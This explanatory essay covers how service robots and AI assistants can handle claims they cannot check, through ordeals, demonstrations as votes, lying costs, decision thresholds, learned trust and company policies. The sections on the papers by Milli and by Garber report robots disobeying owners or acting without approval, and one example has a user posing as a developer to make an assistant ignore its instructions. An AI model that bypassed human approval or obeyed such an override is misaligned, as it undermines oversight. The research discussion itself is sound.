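A visitor with no credits can still make a claim by waiting, walking to a desk or filling in a long form. Economists call such a requirement an ordeal. Ordeals work even for people who come only once, but the time and effort are lost, whereas a spent credit goes to someone else.

Suppose going first is worth 10 to Alice and 2 to Bob. Anyone who makes a claim has priority over anyone who doesn't, and a coin toss decides if both or neither do. A claim raises a user's chance of going first by half, so it is worth 5 to Alice and 1 to Bob. If claiming requires waiting or effort with a burden of 3, Alice will claim and Bob won't. Her turn is worth 10 minus the burden of 3, which leaves 7, compared with an average of 6 from a coin toss. If the burden is more than 4, Bob still won't claim, but the coin toss would have been better overall.

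These figures assume that the ordeal is equally hard for both. Standing in line for five minutes might be a burden of 0.5 for Bob but 6 for Alice, who has an injured leg. Then only Bob will claim, so the robot will serve the less needy user every time.

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) reports a large experiment in Indonesia that compared two ways of choosing households for a cash benefit. In some villages, officials visited households and enrolled those that passed a test of their assets. In others, people first had to go through the ordeal of applying, and officials then gave the applicants the same test. The villages that required applications ended up with much poorer recipients.

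The researchers also made some people travel further to apply, but this brought no additional improvement. *Targeting the poor*, which covers a wider trial in 600 villages, reports that letting people apply cost less to administer than means-testing households. Both findings support using a small ordeal rather than a large one.

The result could have been the opposite. In *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, an earlier version of the study, Alatas and colleagues point out that an hour spent applying costs a rich person more in lost earnings but may be a greater hardship for a poor one. The asset test may also have kept some richer people from applying, since they could expect to fail it. A robot has no such test for pain or fatigue, so it would have to rely on the ordeal alone.

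An operator could look for a condition on priority that people in need would mind less than others. For example, it could give priority only in a slow lift that stops at every floor. Someone who can't climb stairs would still take it, while a fit person in a hurry would probably walk. This would help Alice with her leg but wouldn't help Bob catch his flight.

### Voting by doing the work

Effort can also reveal what people want a robot to do. In an assistance game, a robot tries to help a person whose goals it must learn, partly by watching what the person does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people who want different things. Each person demonstrates a preferred action, the demonstrations act as votes, and the robot tries to do what is best for the group.

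In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that people can sometimes gain by voting falsely under any rule that leaves nothing to chance, unless the rule lets one person decide. His proof assumes that there are three or more possible outcomes and that people may have any preferences. With only two outcomes, nobody can gain by voting falsely in a majority vote. The same is true of picking one person at random and doing what that person wants, but this ignores everyone else.

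A hospital robot, for example, can spend tomorrow's shift carrying meals, medicine or linen. It will do the task that most of three nurses choose, and pick at random if they tie. One nurse has chosen medicine and another linen. The third values help with meals at 0.6, medicine at 0.4 and linen at 0. If she answers honestly, the three-way tie gives her about 0.33 on average. If she says medicine, she gets 0.4 for certain, so she has a reason to lie.

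Now suppose the robot watches which job each nurse does today instead of asking them. To mislead it, the third nurse must spend a shift on medicine, which gives her 0.4 instead of 0.6. Her total is 0.8 if she pretends and about 0.93 if she does the job she prefers, so she no longer gains by misleading the robot.

This doesn't always work. If she valued meals at 0.5, medicine at 0.45 and linen at 0.05, she would get 0.9 by pretending and 0.83 by being honest. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculated how often the problem remains with three voters and three options. If people only announce their choice, misleading the robot can be worthwhile for a third of all the ways a person could divide one unit of value among the options. If they have to act on their choice once themselves, the share falls to a ninth.

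Nurses have even less reason to pretend if they do more of the work themselves. Suppose the robot's choice can never be worth more than 1 to a nurse, and her favourite job is worth 0.2 more to her than any other. She loses at least 0.2 on each shift she spends pretending to prefer another job, so after more than five such shifts she has lost more than she could gain by influencing a single robot shift. If the difference is only 0.05, this takes more than 20 shifts. Fickinger and colleagues prove that enough of this work makes honesty the best choice under any rule, but the nurses then do most of the work the hospital bought the robot for.

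Even honest demonstrations can hide the best compromise. Suppose one person values three jobs at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second job has a combined value of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for each of the others, but neither person would demonstrate it. Both papers propose letting people choose repeatedly while the robot refuses to carry out the same choice twice for the same person. People then have to demonstrate their second and third choices, so the robot learns those too.

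Demonstrations would do little to resolve the conflict at the lift, because Alice and Bob would both be happy to demonstrate going first. They would also be an unsafe way to learn Bob's ethical profile. If his robot watched whom he lets past, he could push ahead of small children so that it recorded a low grade for them, and he would also reach the lift sooner.

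## Acting on claims that cannot be checked

Bob says at the lift that he has chest pain. He has no document to show, a check would take longer than the ride, and nobody would ask a man with chest pain to bid credits. The robot has to decide at once, based only on his word, whether he goes ahead of Alice.

It can at least estimate how often such claims are true. As before, π is the share of users who have a condition, but suppose now that they all report it. Let f be the share of the other users who claim it falsely. The chance that a claim is true is then

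π / (π + (1 − π) × f)

Suppose one user in ten has severe back pain, so that 1,000 users make 100 true claims of it. If 2% of the other 900 lie, they add 18 false claims, and about 85% of all claims are true. If 10% of them lie, they add 90 false claims, and about 53% are true. Neither rate of lying would be surprising given the results of the coin and die experiments.

### What a discount does

Reichert and colleagues hope to add probabilities for claims that nobody can verify. The obvious way to use them is to multiply each grade by the chance that the claim is true. Alice gives health conditions a grade of 5, so if 53% of claims are true, a claim of back pain would count as about 2.6.

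That figure is right on average but wrong for every individual. A user whose back really hurts deserves 5 and gets 2.6, so she has to wait behind someone with a proven condition worth 3, although she should go first. A liar deserves 0 and also gets 2.6, which puts him ahead of anyone whose conditions add up to 2. He still gains from lying, though less than before, so a discount alone does not stop him.

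The discount may stop some other users from lying. Suppose that another 4% of users without back pain would lie for each point a claim earns. If the robot gave every claim the full 5 points, 20% of these users would lie and only 36% of claims would be true. If it then cut the credit, fewer people would lie, so the remaining claims would deserve more credit. The two effects balance at about 2.6 points, with about 10% of users without back pain lying. This discount halves the lying, but honest users also lose about half their credit.

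### How exaggeration and discounting feed each other

Pain also has degrees, so users can exaggerate without inventing anything. Suppose the app asks for a rating from 0 to 10. Each extra point that the robot believes is worth g to the user, and exaggerating by x points causes discomfort of k × x², so big lies feel much worse than small ones. The user does best to stop where one more point would bring as much discomfort as benefit, which is at

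x = g / 2k

If g is 4 and k is 1, everyone adds two points. A robot that knows this can subtract two. But an extra point of exaggeration is still just as rewarding, so users keep adding two. Anyone who reports honestly is worse off, because the robot will treat their 5 as a 3.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, proves a more general version of this. When speakers want a listener to overestimate some quantity, almost all of them overstate it, even though they find lying unpleasant, risky or laborious. The listener expects this and adjusts, so the overstatements don't mislead on average, and the speakers take on the burden of lying for nothing. A speaker can't avoid this by telling the truth, because the listener would adjust for exaggeration anyway.

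Ratings at the top of the scale are harder to interpret. In the simple example, people with pain of 8, 9 and 10 all report 10, and the robot can't tell them apart. If the three levels are equally common, it has to treat them all as 9. Kartik shows that making lying more unpleasant reduces this bunching but never eliminates it. So the ratings are least informative for the people in the worst pain. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) found that a listener could recover the exact truth if claims had no upper limit, because a speaker in a worse state could always make a higher claim, but an app's rating scale has to have a maximum.

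The adjustment also requires the listener to know how much people exaggerate. Kartik and colleagues mention financial analysts whose overoptimistic recommendations deceive some investors. A robot that adds up grades exactly as users report them can be deceived in the same way.

Kartik's work also bears on whether to listen and adjust or to let the person who knows decide. The economist Wouter Dessein had shown that, when lying brings no penalty or discomfort, handing over the decision is better unless the two sides' interests conflict too much. Bob wants the lift whatever his state, so the conflict here could hardly be greater. In Kartik's main example, once lying is uncomfortable enough, listening and adjusting can be the better choice even when the conflict is small. This gives an operator a reason to make lying more uncomfortable, for instance by having users tell a member of staff instead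 of filling in a form, before refining the discount applied to their claims.

### Believing a claim and acting on it

A robot can doubt that Bob has chest pain and still let him through. Its belief depends on how often such claims are true, but its decision should also depend on the harm each mistake would cause.

Let P be the chance that the claim is true. If the robot yields to Bob and the claim is false, Alice has waited for nothing. If the robot refuses and the claim is true, a sick man has waited. The expected losses are

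- yielding: (1 − P) × cost of wrongly yielding
- refusing: P × cost of wrongly refusing

Yielding has the lower loss when

P > cost of wrongly yielding / (cost of wrongly yielding + cost of wrongly refusing)

| Claim | Cost of wrongly yielding | Cost of wrongly refusing | Yield if the chance of truth is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have chest pain", at a lift | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| "I'm tired", at a lift | 1 | 1 | 50% |
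| "I'm a nurse", at a locked medicine store | 20 | 1 | 95% |

A robot should give way to a claim of chest pain even if it thinks the claim is probably false. If ignoring a real emergency is 20 times as bad as giving way to a false claim, the robot should keep giving way until there are 20 false claims for every true one. If one user in 1,000 has a real emergency, this happens when about 2% of the others are faking. At the medicine store, the robot should refuse someone who claims to be a nurse even if it thinks the claim is probably true, because a real nurse who is refused can fetch a colleague with a key, while a thief who gets in may leave with dangerous drugs.

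Multiplying grades by probabilities works badly for emergencies because a five-point scale can't represent a harm 20 times as great as a minute's wait. Chest pain can be graded no higher than 5, so a claim of it with a 10% chance of being true would count as half a point and rank below old age, which Alice grades 2.

The threshold assumes a fixed number of liars, but if reporting chest pain always gets people priority, some regular users will learn to claim it falsely. One remedy is to give people only what their claim calls for. The robot could take Bob up in the lift at once, but to the first-aid room instead of his gate. Someone with a real emergency would want to go there, unlike someone who was just late for a flight. Staff should still let him decline treatment, or people who feel faint will stop mentioning it.

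### When both users claim an emergency

Reichert and colleagues let an emergency overrule the negotiation, but they describe no rule for two at once. Here the robot can't yield to everyone. If Alice goes first, the expected harm is the chance that Bob's claim is true times the harm his waiting would then do, and the other way round if Bob goes first. So the robot should serve whoever has the higher

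chance that the claim is true × harm of waiting if it is

If the robot gives Bob's chest pain a 30% chance of being real and a harm of 20, the expected harm is 6. Alice's scanned boarding pass makes the robot 95% sure that her flight is leaving, and missing it would be a harm of 5, so the expected harm is 4.75. The robot therefore helps Bob first. If missing the flight were a harm of 8, Alice's expected harm would be 7.6 and she would go first, even though a real heart attack is far worse than a missed flight. Many people would find that hard to accept, and an operator might reasonably decide that no number of missed flights outweighs a possible heart attack.

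The timing of a claim can also help the robot judge it. If Bob reported his chest pain only after learning that Alice was ahead of him, the robot should believe him less than if he had reported it on entering the building. If both make the same claim and the robot has no reason to believe one more than the other, the products are equal and the robot applies the default rule. Where possible, it would do better to call a second lift or a member of staff, so that neither user has to lose out.

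### Robots that learn whom to trust

So far the robot has treated everyone's claims alike, but it could instead learn which people tell it the truth. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, searched the literature from 2013 to 2023 and found 101 papers that gave a robot or similar agent a mathematical model of trust and tested it in an experiment. Some of these models estimate how far a person trusts the robot, and others estimate how far the robot should trust a person. The reviewers consider the field to be at an early stage. One of their examples involves trust in a person's competence rather than their honesty. A robot helping to set a table notices that its partner keeps dropping dishes, so it offers to carry the plates and leaves the cutlery to the partner.

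An earlier experiment did deal with lying. In *Would a robot trust you?* (2019), Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues had a humanoid robot, Pepper, play a game that psychologists had used with 90 children aged three to five. Someone hides a sticker in one of two places, then advises the player where to look. Helpers always point to the right place and trickers to the wrong one. Of the children, only the five-year-olds could tell helpers from trickers.

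Pepper recognised each person's face and kept a separate statistical model of each person. For six rounds it looked wherever the person told it to and recorded whether the advice was true. Afterwards, when a helper pointed to a place, Pepper gave that place a 65% chance of holding the sticker. When a tricker pointed to a place, Pepper gave it a 35% chance and looked in the other one. A second version of the software, which could not represent that someone might knowingly say something false, kept treating trickers' advice as true, as the younger children had.

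*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a 2020 study in which Massimiliano Patacchiola and colleagues had two people name familiar objects, such as a ball and a shoe, for the iCub robot. The robot worked out which person was reliable and used that person's names for objects it had never seen.

Unlike a robot at a lift, these robots soon found out who was right. Pepper saw whether the sticker was there, and iCub already knew what a ball was. No robot can observe whether Bob's back hurt. It could judge his honesty by his checkable claims, such as those about his flights, and use the result to decide whether to believe him about his pain. Suppose one regular user in ten is a liar, and half of a liar's checkable claims are false. After four of Bob's claims have turned out true, the chance that he is a liar falls from 10% to 0.7%. But a liar who knows which claims the robot can check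 will tell the truth about those and lie only about his back, so his record will not distinguish him from an honest user.

Trickers are also easier for the robot to handle than real liars. Once the robot notices that someone always points to the wrong place, that person is as useful as someone who always points to the right one. Bob lies only when it benefits him, so the robot can't reverse what he says.

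### Judging a stranger by other people

To decide whether to trust someone it had never met, Pepper assembled ten imaginary rounds from its memories of other people, giving less weight to old events and more to surprising ones, such as a betrayal by a reliable helper. In simulations, the researchers gave the robot eight acquaintances, ranging from all helpers to all trickers, and then introduced a newcomer. The robot tended to trust the newcomer if it had known mostly helpers and to distrust them if it had known mostly trickers. Vinanzi and colleagues wanted the robot to have a "firm but changeable prejudice" that later experience with the person could correct.

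A robot has to begin with some assumptions about a new user, and the values of π and f summarize how earlier users behaved. As long as the robot applies the same values to everyone, no user can complain of being treated worse than another. If it calculates separate values for different groups, users can make that complaint.

Suppose a building has two equal-sized groups of users. In each group, one in ten people has severe back pain. Among the rest, 2% in the first group and 10% in the second falsely claim to have it. If the robot makes a separate estimate for each group, a user with a bad back gets 4.2 points in the first group and 2.6 in the second. Both users have the same pain and have been equally honest, but the second loses credit because of other people's lies. With a single estimate for everyone, both would get 3.2.

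Separate estimates can also be self-fulfilling. If half of the honest users in the second group stop reporting their pain because the robot never seems to believe them, the share of true claims in that group falls from 53% to 36%. The next update will then cut the group's credit to 1.8 points, although nobody in it has become less honest. If the robot also checks that group more often, it will catch more liars there and fewer in the other group, which will seem to confirm the estimates.

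The separate figures are more accurate at the start, and an insurer would use them. But the extra accuracy matters little when only a minute's wait is at stake, and a passenger can't control whether strangers who resemble her are honest. A robot can get much of the same accuracy by taking into account what is claimed and in what situation. In an airport at six in the evening, it may reasonably believe "I'm late" less often than "I can't see the buttons", whoever makes the claim. A regular user's own record is also fairer evidence than her group's, but to use it the robot has to recognise her and keep the data that RobEthiChor deletes.

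### When a machine should obey

Computer scientists have asked a more general question about deference, which is when a machine should follow a person's orders if it could work out for itself what the person wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that wants exactly what its owner wants but doesn't know what that is. The owner knows, gives orders, and sometimes makes mistakes. The chance that she gives a particular order is proportional to

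exp(value of the order to her / β)

where β measures how error-prone she is. If the better of two orders is worth 2 more to her than the other and β is 2, she gives the better order 73% of the time.

A robot that always obeys can never do better than its owner's orders, but one that watches many orders can estimate what the owner cares about and notice when an order doesn't fit. Milli and colleagues prove that if the owner ever errs, the best possible robot will sometimes disobey her. The more error-prone she is, the more the robot gains by disobeying in the long run, though it also takes longer to learn from her.

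The proof assumes that the robot understands what sort of thing its owner might care about. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that might matter, a robot that lacked some of those features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Suppose a guide robot knows about distance and stairs but not about crowds. A woman who is anxious in crowds tells it to take the long corridor, but it concludes that she has made a mistake and takes the short one. In the simulations, giving the robot extra features that didn't matter did much less harm and made it more obedient.

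Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model of people is missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and counts how often its own estimate would have led it to do the same thing. If its estimate often disagrees even with a person's first order, its model is probably wrong, and it should keep obeying. RobEthiChor can also lack features, because it has a fixed list of reasons for letting someone go first. If it offered an "other reason" box and many people filled it in, that would suggest the list is missing some.

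Much of this depends on the owner's errors being accidental. Averaging ten of Bob's pain ratings will give a result near the truth if some are too high and others too low, but it won't remove the error if he adds two points every time because it gets him the lift. The assumption of a shared goal also fails, because the robot at the lift is supposed to be fair to Alice and Bob isn't trying to be.

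The results do hold for orders that affect only the person who gives them. If Bob asks the robot to take the ramp or to walk more slowly, he has nothing to gain from misleading it, and the main risk is that he is mistaken or that the robot doesn't understand his reasons. Milli and colleagues' advice to err on the side of obedience applies fully in such cases.

### When each side knows something the other does not

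Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, looked at a person and an AI assistant who want the same result but have different information. The assistant can act, wait for the person's approval or switch itself off. In their main example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether its code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

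| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. They can raise the average to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user is then better off even though the assistant bypasses her in half of all cases and she never makes a mistake.

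When one side knows everything the other does, the better-informed side can decide. When each knows something the other doesn't, Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information can have the odd effect of making the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant asks every time if the woman sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the best plan has the assistant ask less often, because the two of them can divide the work more finely. The average value rises from 1 to 1.33. A designer who wanted the assistant to stay under the woman's control would have to weigh that gain against the loss of deference.

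At the lift, Bob knows how he feels and the robot knows what Alice has told it. If everyone wanted the same result, only one side would need to tell the other everything. The robot can't tell Bob about Alice's health, so Bob would tell the robot about his, and the robot would decide. Garber and colleagues show that this works as well as any arrangement could, but only because the two players they study share a goal, so neither has a reason to send a false message. Bob does have a reason to send one, which makes his message less reliable.

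A robot's questions can reveal information that strategic users could exploit. In the file example, the assistant asks only about modern code, so the woman can infer from its question which kind of code it has. Similarly, if a robot asks "Is your errand urgent?" only when someone else is waiting, users will learn that whenever it asks, answering "yes" would benefit them. The robot should instead ask everyone at the start, whether or not there is a conflict.

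### "I am a nurse"

AI assistants that answer questions in writing often receive claims they can't check. For example, a user might say she is a nurse and ask for the highest safe dose of a painkiller. The companies that build these assistants have had to write down what they should do in such cases.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, recommends that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that is best for the whole group. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to do serious harm, and help with others even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little damage. This is the threshold rule in words. Claude may say more about medicines when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, but it should remember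 that people pose as doctors to get round its limits.

The setting can be better evidence than the claim. Suppose 2% of the people who use a public chatbot are nurses and 5% of the rest would falsely say they are. Then 29% of those who say they are nurses are telling the truth. In an app for hospital staff, where 60% of users are nurses, 97% of such claims would be true at the same rate of false claims. Anthropic accordingly lets the businesses that build on Claude tell it to trust their users more than usual. It also wants Claude to be more suspicious of a request to loosen its behaviour than of a request to be more careful. A service robot could likewise slow down for a user who says she is frail without asking for proof, even if it would require proof before letting her go first.

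OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules above those of the developer who built an app, and the developer's above the user's. In one example, a user claims to be the app's developer and asks the assistant to ignore its instructions. The assistant should not believe this, because a real developer could simply change the instructions. Anthropic similarly tells Claude to be suspicious of claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Both claims are doubtful because an honest person would have a better way to get the same thing. The same test would work at the medicine store, where a real nurse normally has a key.

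The two companies have also considered who is to blame when a user lies. In an example from OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, the assistant should help a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch out for. If the shopkeeper is really a thief, OpenAI regards that as human misuse rather than a fault in the assistant, and it may act against the user's account. In an earlier version of its text, which became public in late 2025, Anthropic similarly held that someone who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for what follows. It also held that Claude has behaved reasonably if it made sensible use of what it knew.

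That seems right as a judgement about blame. If Bob invents his chest pain, Alice should be angry with Bob and not with the robot. But she waits just as long whoever is at fault, and a wrong dose harms a patient just as much when the robot was lied to by someone posing as a nurse. So the threshold should reflect the full harm, and blame matters only afterwards, if somebody can find the liar and penalise him.

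### Where companies stop taking users' word

AI companies have decided that a user's word isn't enough for some purposes, most clearly for establishing age. A child asked for a date of birth soon learns which dates are accepted, and the children who lie are the ones the question is meant to identify.

In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18. It bases the estimate on the age they have given, how long the account has existed, and when and how they use it. If OpenAI concludes that a user may be a minor, or can't tell, it applies its stricter settings for teenagers. An adult given these settings by mistake can prove their age to an outside company, for instance with a selfie.

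This default follows from OpenAI's view that the harm of treating a child as an adult is greater than the nuisance of treating an adult as a child. The adult can correct the mistake, but many adults may have to. If 100 of 1,000 users are minors, an estimate that catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would flag 90 minors and 45 adults. A third of the users with teenage settings would then be adults, and they could change the settings only by giving up some privacy. These error rates are invented, but any estimate that leans towards caution will put some adults in this position.

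Computer security is a harder case because people defending a network and people attacking it may ask the same question. In February 2026, OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which people who do security work can verify their identity so that the safeguards on its models interfere with their work less often. Verification doesn't show what someone intends, since criminals can also prove who they are. But it gives users more to lose by lying, because an anonymous user who is caught can open another account.

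A robot's operator could decide when to ask for proof in the same way. For the locked medicine store, the robot should ask for a staff badge, because the threshold is 95% and a real nurse will nearly always have one. For the lift, requiring everyone to identify themselves would deter some liars and save someone else a minute, but it would also create a record of who was ill, when and where.
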